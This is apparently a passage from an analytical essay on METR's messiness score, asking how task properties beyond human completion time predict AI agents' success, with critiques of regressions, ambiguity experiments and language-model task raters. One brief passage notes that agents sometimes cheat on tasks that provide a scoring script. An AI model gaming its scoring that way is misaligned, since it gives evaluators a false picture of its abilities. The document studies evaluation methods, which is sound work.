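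A reader of the critique reran METR's regression of average success on length without the very short tasks. Length then explained 51% of the variation, down from 83% in the original graph. On HCAST alone, it explained 48%. The slope barely changed. Someone who had helped build the suite replied that a narrower range of lengths lowers this percentage. That is correct, but the messiness regression uses the narrower range. Measured length leaves about half the variation on those tasks unexplained, and topic, training and other influences that correlate with messiness could explain much of it.

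### Noisy human times and related tasks

Random errors in the human times make messiness look more harmful than it is. They weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, so METR's adjustment removes only part of length's real effect. Some of the rest is attributed to messiness, because messy tasks tend to be long.

The resulting error is probably small. In the HCAST rerun, success fell by 7.7 points per doubling of task length. If a fifth of the variation in measured lengths is noise, and each additional messiness factor goes with tasks about 1.5 times as long (0.58 doublings), the length effect left in the data would be 0.2 × 0.58 × 7.7, or about 0.9 points per factor, compared with the published slope of 8.1.

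Errors that depend on messiness could matter more. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some task lengths too short, and if people fail more often on messy tasks, the underestimates will be largest there. The curve will then predict too high a success rate on those tasks, so agents will fall short of it even if messiness causes them no special trouble. Expert estimates could also introduce errors, and Nguyen and Fithian report that they make up 29% of the human times in the enlarged suite.

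Task families make the slope less certain without pushing it in a predictable direction. Tasks in the same family share most of their messiness labels, but they also share a topic, a set of files and any faults in their design. The regression can't separate messiness from these other possible causes of a family's difficulty.

A single family can noticeably affect the result. For example, a family could have six tasks similar to "blackbox", each with a messiness score of 6 and an excess success rate of −40 points. If all 97 tasks count equally and messiness has a standard deviation of 2, this family would contribute about 1.7 of the 8.1 points. METR's main analysis gives less weight to large families, but the paper doesn't state whether the messiness regression does the same. Dropping one family at a time and refitting the line would show how much the result depends on each one.

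Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and METR's curve were right, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. So eight runs on one task provide much less evidence than one run on each of eight unrelated tasks.

Their second version offers a way to separate some of these influences. It describes the difficulty of a task as:

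difficulty = *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*) + family effect + task effect

Adding a messiness term would test whether the score explains difficulty that a better length curve does not, while accounting for the similarity of tasks within a family. It would also avoid the two-step problem, because length and messiness would be in the same model.

Another option is to use far more tasks. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) relates agents' success on 51,000 coding tasks to properties of the required code change, the project and the issue description. A sample that large could support separate estimates for many properties. But the researchers didn't assign those properties at random, so even a very precise correlation could have another cause, and finding out whether a property causes failure would require changing it.

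### METR's file-name experiment

METR ran one such experiment with a messier version of the folder-search task. It measured both agents and people on both versions, which is necessary to test messiness at a fixed length. On the messier version, o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, and the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. This result goes against the correlation, since o1's excess success rate rose by about 33 points.

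But the researchers changed both the file and folder names and the wording of the question. Kwa and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to the new wording, because o1 no longer searched for "AR report", a term the relevant file didn't contain. If they are right, the original question was misleading, and correcting it may have helped o1 more than the meaningless file names hurt it.

Running o1 on four versions of the task, one for each combination of old or new wording and old or new file names, would separate the effects of the two changes. If the wording explains the result, o1 should improve when only the wording changes, and do the same or worse when only the file names change.

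The number of runs is ambiguous too. Kwa and colleagues write that they ran "agents" about a hundred times "across" the two versions, which most naturally means a hundred runs in total. Those runs may also include agents other than o1. The 34% figure implies at least 29 attempts, because no success rate from fewer attempts rounds to 34%. The table shows how the strength of the evidence changes with the number of runs, assuming each version had the same number.

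| o1 runs on each version | 95% interval for the change in success | Chance of a gap at least this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −9 to +41 points | 21% |
| 50 | −3 to +35 points | 10% |
| 100 | +2 to +30 points | 2% |

A hundred runs on each version would make it fairly clear that o1 did better on the new one, but with a hundred in total, the data would also be consistent with no change or a slight decline. The researchers had tried several modifications and reported this one as the most notable. A surprising result is more likely when there are several to choose from, so even the 2% in the last row overstates the evidence.

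The human times are also uncertain, and about half of the 33-point rise in excess success comes from them. Kwa and colleagues don't say how many people attempted each version. If only one person did, METR's estimate of the spread in individual times implies that two equally long tasks would have measured times at least as far apart as 24 and 53 minutes in about half of cases. With three people per version, this would still happen in about a quarter of cases.

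### Taking information out of software tasks

Larger experiments have tested one kind of messiness, missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python project issues that human reviewers had judged well specified. An agent has to change the code to resolve each issue, and the project's tests determine whether it has succeeded.

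The researchers compared three conditions:

- *Full.* The agent received the original issue.
- *Hidden.* It received a summary that GPT-4o had written to describe the problem without the details needed to solve it.
- *Interaction.* It received the same summary but had to ask questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue.

The code and tests stayed the same. On average the summaries retained only about 18% of the words in the original issues.

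All six models did significantly better when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, and significantly better still with the full issue. Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Since the same issues appear in all three conditions, differences in topic or length between tasks can't explain these results.

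But the conditions differed in more than the issue text. Agents in the full condition also received hints from the developers' discussion of the issue. The simulated user had these hints too, and the names of the files that needed changing. Both additions probably make a vague issue look more harmful than it is. The summaries were also vaguer than most naturally incomplete issues, which more often include code snippets, error messages or steps to reproduce the fault.

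Prior knowledge may have had the opposite effect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from memory and guessed correctly. If the model had seen the projects or their fixes during training, the experiment would understate how much vague descriptions hurt performance on unfamiliar code.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed information more selectively. It identified six kinds of information that issues often lack, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote each issue three times, leaving out different kinds. The researchers tested one agent, which used the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B, on 700 of the rewrites, each missing one to three kinds. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the full issues to 23.7% on the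 rewrites.

If the 700 results were independent, the margin of error on this 20-point fall would be about 5 points either way. The finding agrees with the first experiment but isn't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap and both used the same benchmark. Missing error information seemed to matter most, followed by missing implementation details, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only suggestive. The paper is also inconsistent about how often real issues lack each kind of information. Its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text has them the other way round.

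#### Correct solutions that fail the tests

In both experiments, the tests still required everything in the original issue. An agent could sensibly solve the vaguer request and still fail because it had not guessed an unstated detail. Its low score would then be partly due to a flaw in the scoring.

This happens even with unaltered benchmark tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce details the task never mentions, and flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. By their count, accepting the affected solutions would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission. If all of these were among the roughly 115 flagged tasks, the 57-point gap would shrink by at least half.

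A task whose test has a hidden requirement could earn METR's point for a non-explicit scoring description, and a low success rate on it would make success appear to fall more sharply with messiness. At least one person completed each task in METR's suite using the instructions provided, which makes this problem less likely. But one success doesn't rule out a hidden requirement, since that person may have happened to choose the approach the scoring accepts.

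#### How long the vague versions take people

The two experiments on missing information show that agents fail more often when information is removed. But METR claims that messy tasks are harder for agents than the time they take people would predict. A vague issue would slow people down too, and neither experiment timed people on the altered issues, so they don't test this claim.

The average slope of METR's curves, a drop of about 0.6 in the log-odds of success per doubling of task length, gives a rough estimate of how much longer the rewritten issues would have to take people for length alone to explain the fall in success. The fall from 43.8% to 23.7% lowers the log-odds by 0.92, which corresponds to 0.92/0.6, or about 1.5 doublings. If the rewritten issues take people about 2.9 times as long as the originals, the added length accounts for the whole fall, and the excess success rate doesn't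 change. If they take only 50% longer, most of the fall reflects difficulty for agents that length doesn't explain.

A threefold increase is plausible, since outside baseliners took much longer than maintainers on issues from METR's own code base. Some of the rewritten issues might be impossible for a person who cannot ask questions, and METR's method cannot assign a length to a task that nobody completes.

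## Later schemes that use language models as raters

METR had three people rate 104 tasks. A language model can read a task's files, apply a written rubric and explain each answer cheaply enough to rate thousands of tasks. By 2026, several research teams were using models this way. One analysis comes closest to repeating the messiness experiment because it covers METR's own tasks and compares the ratings with how far agents' results differed from predictions based on task length.

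### GPT-5.4 inside METR's tasks

The capabilities-spike analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is named for the observation that AI agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than at others. It examines which properties of a task predict how well agents do. One hypothesis came from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had written that agents do best on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. METR had made a similar guess about why agents do better on another set of tasks, MirrorCode, than on METR's main suite. MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and AI companies may already train on similar tasks.

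The author placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The model had the same tools as an agent attempting the task, so it could open files, run commands and read any scoring code. The author told it to grade the task without solving it. For each factor, it gave a grade, an explanation based on what it had found, a confidence level from 1 to 10 and any reason for doubt.

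The rubric has 20 yes-or-no factors that GPT-5.4 judged directly, and six more that combine them. Many concern feedback, such as whether the agent can check its exact score any number of times. Others concern whether the agent could solve the task using approaches it already knows. A third group covers the structure of the work, including whether the task breaks down into pieces that each take an expert less than 5% of the total time, and whether experts could hand the work over to each other partway through.

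GPT-5.4 also rated three properties on longer scales, including how much harder the task is for AI than for people, from −10 to 10. The author's list of tested factors omits these three. Testing the rating of relative difficulty would have shown whether the model's overall impression of a task predicts more than its answers to specific questions.

The author refined the factors, the prompt and the measures on a small subset of the tasks before running the full analysis. The author also pre-registered the factors, which means recording in advance which ones to test. Three of them went on a list of the most promising, and at least two of these were combinations:

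- *ENI* (easy to check, no novel ideas) is present if the agent can cheaply check a good proxy for its score and needs no idea beyond those on the internet or in the task's materials.
- *SSKB* is present if the agent can improve its solution in small steps by combining known approaches, or if the task is so routine that it doesn't need to.

### How the factors compare with METR's

In GPT-5.4's rubric, a 1 generally marks a property that should make a task easier for agents, whereas a 1 on METR's list marks one that should make it harder. The table shows the closest matches between the two.

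| METR's messiness factor | Closest factor in GPT-5.4's rubric | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limited; not easily resettable; irreversible mistake availability | Cheap resetting | One factor replaces three |
| No provided verification mechanisms | Five factors about checking the score | Some also count checks that the agent builds itself |
| Non-explicit scoring description | Reliable check against a known pass mark | Covers only part of what the instructions might leave out |
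| Difficult counterfactuals | Easy credit attribution | Asks whether luck can decide the result, not whether the agent can trace causes |
| Novel situation | No novel ideas; only known approaches | Asks what a solution requires, not whether the task has an unusual constraint |

GPT-5.4's ratings have no close match for METR's other nine factors, which include whether the environment changes, whether an opponent exploits mistakes, whether the agent has to coordinate in real time and whether the task comes from real life. GPT-5.4 also rated several properties that METR's list leaves out, such as whether a task resembles those that AI companies train on.

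The author tested each factor separately and never added them up. Most of the combined factors require every component to be present, so they don't work like totals either.

That requirement loses information if each property helps a little by itself. Suppose three unrelated properties are each present in half the tasks, and each raises the success rate by 8 percentage points. A count of the three would capture all the variation in success rate that they cause. A factor that requires all three would capture 43% of it, and any one property alone would capture 33%.

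### Three measures and a correction

For each model and task, the author subtracted the model's observed success rate from the rate predicted by its fitted curve. This is METR's excess success rate with the sign reversed, so a positive value means that the task is harder for AI than its length suggests. The author averaged these values over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), then compared them with each factor in three ways:

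- *Correlation* between the factor and the averaged value.
- *Mean difference* between tasks with the factor and tasks without it.
- *Sign discrimination*, which ignores tasks very close to the prediction and measures how well the factor predicts whether the others are easier or harder than expected.

The author set the signs so that a positive result always means the factor goes with tasks that are easier for AI.

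The first two measures contain nearly the same information. For a yes-or-no factor, the correlation is the mean difference multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and divided by the standard deviation of the averaged values, where *p* is the share of tasks with the factor. Sign discrimination adds different information because it weights a near miss and a total failure equally.

The author estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which redraws the sample of tasks many times and recalculates each measure. The charts show 90% intervals, although they are labeled 95% in an appendix. The author chose 90% because the hypotheses were directional. A factor passes only if its whole interval lies above zero, so a useless factor has a 5% chance of passing.

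Because the study tested so many factors, the author widened these intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 25 tests, the threshold becomes 0.2%, and the intervals become about 1.6 times as wide if the estimates follow a normal distribution. The correction is stricter than necessary when factors overlap, as these do.

### A mostly null result

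None of the three most promising factors passed. The author plots the estimates and describes the effects as small and the intervals as wide. One effect was in the wrong direction.

After the correction, just one factor in the wider set passed, barely and on a single measure. That factor, *only known approaches*, applies to a task only if the agent already knows the steps of each method at least roughly. Few factors passed even without the correction. Dividing each departure by the amount of chance variation expected at that success rate didn't meaningfully change the results.

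The single exception is weak evidence because the correction allowed for the number of factors but not for the three measures. If no factor had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass on at least one measure could be as high as 15%.

The author still believes the spike exists, but is now more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe it. Based on transcripts, the author's best guess is that agents do well on tasks that are close to their training data and on tasks that let them keep making small improvements. The one factor that passed fits the first part of this guess.

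### Why the result differs from METR's

In METR's data, messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success. A year later, almost none of a longer list of factors showed a clear effect on the same kind of tasks. The author's leading explanation is that METR's suite covers too narrow a range of tasks, nearly all of them automatically scored software work. The narrow range may make the spike hard to see there, but it can't explain the difference from METR's result, which came from much the same tasks. Errors in the human times also affected both analyses.

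#### One factor at a time

A more promising explanation is that METR tested a sum. Even if METR's result were exactly right, each factor by itself would have a weak correlation with success. Suppose, as before, that each factor is present in 20% of tasks and that the total has a standard deviation of 2:

1. The total's variance is 4, so the average factor's covariance with the total is 4/16, or 0.25.
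2. Each factor has a standard deviation of 0.4, so its correlation with the total is 0.25/(0.4 × 2), or 0.31.
3. The total's correlation with excess success is −0.50. If a factor is related to success only through the total, its own correlation is 0.31 × −0.50, or −0.16.

A typical factor would then explain about 2.4% of the variation, a tenth of what the total explains. The table shows how often a test would detect a correlation of this size. The first row assumes about 160 independent tasks, the number in METR's enlarged suite without the 66 very short tasks. The second row treats the data as equivalent to 60 independent tasks, because tasks within a family are similar.

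| Equivalent number of independent tasks | Detected without the correction | Detected with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 63% | 18% |
| 60 | 33% | 5% |

The corrected results are only weak evidence against METR's finding, since an effect of that size would usually fail the corrected test. The uncorrected results are stronger evidence. If most of the new factors mattered as much as METR's apparently did, between a third and two thirds of them should have passed without correction, but few did. This suggests that the typical effect was smaller, but not necessarily zero.

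#### Different factors and newer models

The effect could be smaller because the rubric omits most of METR's factors, including a changing environment and unwritten standards. If those two factors produced much of METR's slope, GPT-5.4's ratings would not capture their effect.

Selection may also have inflated the original result, because Kwa and colleagues chose their factors after seeing agents fail on many of the same tasks. The 2026 author had also looked at transcripts and tried the rubric on some of the tasks, but pre-registration left less room to choose factors that happened to fit the full results.

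The models were also much stronger. An agent with a five-hour time horizon and the average slope has a predicted success rate of 88% on a half-hour task. If it completes nearly all such tasks, including the messy ones, the messy and tidy tasks will have almost the same excess success rate. Only the harder tasks can then show an effect of messiness, and there are fewer of them.

A researcher could separate these explanations by having a language model apply METR's sixteen definitions to every task, then testing how well the total predicts success for the 2025 and the 2026 models. If the slope appeared only for the older models, then probably either agents had improved or METR's factors fitted the older models' failures too closely. If it appeared for neither, the new ratings and the original ones would be the first things to doubt.

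#### Errors in the ratings and the scores

GPT-5.4 graded the tasks without seeing the four agents' results, which removes one source of hindsight. But the author made only limited spot checks and reports no agreement with a second rater. Some of the questions are also hard for any outsider to answer. For example, GPT-5.4 had to guess whether a task was close to an AI company's training data, which the companies don't publish.

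GPT-5.4 also had no reference solutions, which the author thinks might have helped it judge how much new thinking a task needs. Without one, a rater may wrongly judge that a standard method will work. GPT-5.4 is also closely related to two of the four agents, so it may make the same mistakes about which tasks are routine. It would then give favourable ratings to the tasks on which those agents unexpectedly fail.

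Scoring every run with cheating as zero could also hide a real effect, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating may be easier in tasks that give the agent a scoring script, which is one of the properties that should help agents succeed. Suppose a script raises the honest success rate from 60% to 70%, but agents then cheat in 15% of runs. The recorded success rate would be 0.85 × 70%, or 59.5%, so the data would not show the benefit.

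### Demand scales from 0 to 5

The capabilities-spike author suspected that yes-or-no factors were too crude. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had already built a graded alternative in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5+. Each level has three example questions.

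Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Task length is therefore one of the scales, whereas METR keeps length separate and asks what messiness adds to it. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

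GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they defined a model's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. This is similar to METR's 50% time horizon, but uses demand level instead of time.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the 2026 journal version, gives an example. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, demand around level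 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3% correctly. Someone who knew only that both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning could not have predicted this gap.

#### Agreement with people

Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of questions. They measured agreement with the index *r*<sub>WG</sub>, which in its usual form is:

*r*<sub>WG</sub> = 1 − (variance between raters / variance expected from random ratings)

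Agreement among the five people ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 scales and averaged 0.83. They then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers after seeing one another's. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. The 2025 preprint describes the GPT-4o figures as *r*<sub>WG</sub> in one place and as rank correlations in another, but Zhou and colleagues give them as *r*<sub>WG</sub> in the journal version.

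If raters chose among the six levels at random, with each level equally likely, their ratings would have a variance of 2.92. So an index of 0.83 means that raters typically differed from their average by about 0.7 of a level, which is good agreement for questions as loose as how much critical thinking something requires.

But this index handles rare properties differently from kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each level. Suppose two raters both rate 90 of 100 questions as 0, and on each of the other ten, one rater gives a 3 and the other a 0. They never agree that a question has any demand, yet the index is 0.85 if we average the variance over all the questions. Most questions in this collection get a 0 for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning, so a high index on those scales is reassuring only if the sample that people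 rated included enough questions with higher levels.

#### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict success on questions left out of the analysis. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest based on word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

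The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
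| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the ratings grows as the new questions become less familiar. This matters for messiness because a score like METR's is meant to support conclusions about work outside the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to HCAST without reporting how well it predicted results on held-out tasks.

The quality of the predictions varied widely between models. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the collection has too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. In the preprint, they also report that six of the 18 scales predict success nearly as well as the full set.

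#### What the scales leave out

The scales contain very little of what METR calls messiness. Three of METR's factors have loose counterparts:

- *Novel situation* resembles atypicality, but atypicality asks how likely it is that a similar question has appeared in books, tests or online. An unusual constraint can be hard whether or not it is on record.
- *Information seeking required* resembles the scale for identifying relevant information. That scale is about recognising what matters in a problem, whereas METR's factor requires the agent to go and find something out.
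- *Suboptimal behaviour exploited* overlaps with modelling other minds, since predicting an opponent helps an agent defend itself. But a question about someone's beliefs can demand a lot of this without anyone punishing a mistake.

The other thirteen factors have no scale of their own. The rubrics don't cover changing environments, limited resources, irreversible mistakes, real-time coordination or missing ways to check an answer. There was little reason to include them, because a written question stays the same while a model answers it, and the model can't break anything. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions.

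METR's "blackbox" task, for example, could have high levels on the scales for reasoning and for learning from examples. A version with unlimited free queries would have the same levels, even though that change could remove up to four of the task's messiness points.

The method could still be useful for rating messiness. A scale for how hard a task is to reset might run from 0, where one command undoes any action, to 5, where a reasonable first step can make success impossible. But the existing scales were accurate on written questions, which is no evidence that new scales would predict how agents perform in changing environments.

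### Ratings of coding tasks

*Agent psychometrics* applies a similar approach to agents. It uses ratings that a person can read, as well as numbers taken from the internal state of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 rates the problem statement, tests and reference solution on properties such as the complexity of the fix, the knowledge required and how easily someone could verify the result. GPT-5.4 separately explores the task's environment and rates the state of the code. Together they rate 28 features, and the main analysis uses 15 of them.

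The researchers tested these ratings on four coding benchmarks. They hid a fifth of each benchmark's tasks at a time and predicted which agents would succeed on them. The table compares the ratings with a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate, and with a model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones. All the figures are AUROC.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With the ratings | All results known |
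|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Python issues) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder issues, more varied projects) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The ratings close about half the gap between the baseline and the best possible result on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on the others. They also help on a benchmark left out of the predictor's training data, raising the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and from 0.64 to 0.74 for GSO.

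GPT-5.4 had no reference solutions for METR's tasks, which is a concern because a rater without the solution may miss something important on some kinds of task. On GSO, adding the solution to everything else the raters could see raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77. On Terminal-Bench, it made almost no difference.

The choice of rater also mattered on GSO. A predictor that combined the ratings with embeddings scored 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main rater, 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.70 with GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores for the same three raters were within 0.01 of each other. These scores measure how useful each model's ratings are for prediction, so two raters can score equally well while disagreeing about many tasks.

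These ratings predict whether agents succeed, not whether they do better or worse than human task length would predict, so the findings don't confirm METR's result. *Agent psychometrics* cites evidence that difficulty estimated from agents' results rises in line with the logarithm of the time people need. A rating for the complexity of a fix could therefore predict success largely because complex fixes take longer. To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, the researchers would need human times for the same tasks.

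*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* predicts success from 54 features calculated from each issue's reference solution, code and instructions. A model based on decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.86, while logistic regression reached only 0.75. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as METR's score does with equal weights. The researchers conclude that the features do not combine in a simple additive way. If messiness factors behave similarly, a simple count of them loses some predictive power, though METR's suite is too small to fit a much more complex model.

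The tree-based approach explained 41% of the variation in tasks' success rates. Better features could not have explained all the rest, because repeated runs had mixed results on 17.7% of the tasks, and no fixed description of a task can predict which of those runs will succeed.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) extends this kind of prediction beyond coding. It uses 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including web navigation, general computer use and cybersecurity, and results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers first estimate each task's difficulty from these results, then train a predictor to estimate that difficulty from information available before any agent attempts the task. This information includes descriptions of the environment and the agent's available actions, which a language model writes when the benchmark doesn't supply them.

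Such descriptions could record whether a website changes during the task or whether an action is final, which the scales for written questions cannot do. A collection of this size would also contain many more examples of METR's rarer factors than a set of 104 tasks can. But the collection's measure of difficulty comes only from agents' results, so it combines the effects of messiness and length. Separating them would again require timing people on the tasks. This is the slow and expensive part of METR's method, and language model raters do not replace it.

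## Applying the score to real work

A manager can reasonably use the messiness score to estimate an AI agent's chance of success on a project that resembles METR's tasks. The agent's time horizon gives a success rate for a benchmark task of the same length as the project. The manager then rates the project on the sixteen factors and subtracts 8.1 percentage points for each factor above the average. Most projects, however, are messier, longer and more dependent on knowledge of the organisation than METR's tasks.

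### Beyond the rated range

None of the tasks METR rated scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues give writing a good research paper a score of 9 to 15. A score of 12, the middle of that range, is 8.8 points above the average, so the line predicts a success rate 71 percentage points below what the task's length implies. The rate can fall that far only if the prediction from length alone is above 71%. With the average slope, the task would have to be shorter than about a third of the agent's time horizon.

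Converting the messiness penalty into extra task length avoids impossible success rates, but the result is very imprecise. With the published slope, a task with a score of 12 is as hard as a task with an average score that is 28 times as long. The rough 95% interval for the slope is 4 to 12 points per factor, which gives a multiplier between 5 and 145. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of anywhere from seven minutes to three hours on these messier ones.

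Even that range assumes that the ninth factor lowers the success rate as much as the fourth does. A task with twelve of the sixteen factors must also include several of the rare ones, which barely influenced the fitted slope.

Length also makes the score harder to apply to real work. METR's longest task takes people 30 hours, and a research paper might take 500. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, length alone predicts a success rate of about 5% on the paper, so messiness can't lower it much further. For projects this long, it matters more how messiness affects when agents start to succeed.

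It is unclear what success on a very long project would mean. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that every task in its suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve collaboration. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

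### Progress on messier and tidier tasks

On tasks under an hour, agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of METR's suite. This is the main evidence on whether messiness slows progress. Kwa and colleagues found no plateau in the messier half and no sign of much slower improvement there.

Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. In an invented example, success rises from 40% to 80% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones. On METR's curve with the average slope, those gains correspond to 3.0 and 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, so agents would have improved faster on the messy tasks. With different starting points, equal 40-point gains could mean slower progress on them.

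METR's comparison could also have missed a substantially slower rate of improvement on messy tasks. Suppose each half contains the equivalent of 20 independent short tasks, and improvement varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves would then be about 25 points.

The messier half is also tidy by workplace standards. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the tidier half averages about 1.6 and the messier half about 4.8. The messier half's average is then closer to the tidier half's than to even the lowest estimate for a research paper. Few short tasks have high scores, so the messier tasks in the comparison of tasks under an hour may be even tidier.

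The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in ordinary work, tasks connect to other tasks, goals change during a project, and it may be unclear what needs doing. People can also disagree about whether the finished work is good. A METR task can score 5 without any of these features, since it also gets points for things like limiting the agent's queries. The similar trends are evidence that a few extra complications don't slow progress much, but office work differs from METR's messier tasks more than those tasks differ from its less messy ones.

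### A fixed penalty or a slower trend

A fixed penalty changes forecasts much less than a slower trend does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about eight doublings longer. At 218 days per doubling, agents would reach that horizon 4.8 years after o1's release.

If messiness divides every horizon by the same number *k*, agents need log<sub>2</sub> *k* more doublings, each taking the usual time. If the trend is slower instead, all eight doublings take longer. The table shows the results for the messiness penalties calculated from the published slope.

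| Change to the forecast | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Horizons half as long | 0.6 years |
| Three extra messiness factors (horizons 3.4 times shorter) | 1.1 years |
| A messiness score of 12 (horizons 28 times shorter) | 2.9 years |
| Doubling time 50% longer | 2.4 years |
| Doubling time twice as long | 4.8 years |

A fixed penalty delays the forecast less when progress is faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a four-month doubling time for the time horizons in METR's plot. At that pace, a 28-fold penalty delays the forecast by only about 19 months.

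This reasoning assumes that the penalty stays the same as tasks get longer, and it may not. A real one-hour job might be about as messy as a one-hour METR task, while a real one-month project is much messier than anything METR could build. Suppose the gap grows by half a messiness factor each time task length doubles. One factor is equivalent to about 0.54 doublings, so an agent would need 1.27 doublings on METR's tasks for each doubling on real work. The doubling time for real work would then be 277 days instead of 218, and reaching a one-month horizon would take 6.1 years instead of 4.8. A penalty that looks fixed across short tasks can therefore grow with task length and make progress on real work slower than the METR trend.

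### Missing context

An agent can also fail at work that isn't messy, because it lacks the context that experienced employees have. Kwa and colleagues' evidence on this is very limited. It comes from five issues in METR's own code base, one of which they split in two. The table shows the four of these six pieces of work that have outside times. The last two columns are predictions calculated from o1's 39-minute horizon and the average slope. They are only roughly comparable with o1's scores, which include partial credit.

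| Issue | Maintainer's time | Outsider's time | o1's average score | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from outsider's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash on a missing file path | 5 min | 81 min | 0.875 | 86% | 35% |
| Change the weighting of runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 64% | 28% |
| Part of a split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0.85 | 86% | 38% |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0 | 86% | 32% |

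On average, o1 scored 0.43. This is closer to the 33% success rate predicted from outsiders' times than to the 80% predicted from maintainers' times, so outsiders' times are the better guide, as Kwa and colleagues also concluded from the three models they tested. However, o1 did very well on two issues and failed entirely on the others, and four issues are too few for a reliable ratio. The 113-minute attempt was also not good enough to merge.

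The human outsiders sometimes had to look up a tool or a statistical method, while the models knew the tools and methods but had trouble with the wider demands of working in a real code base.

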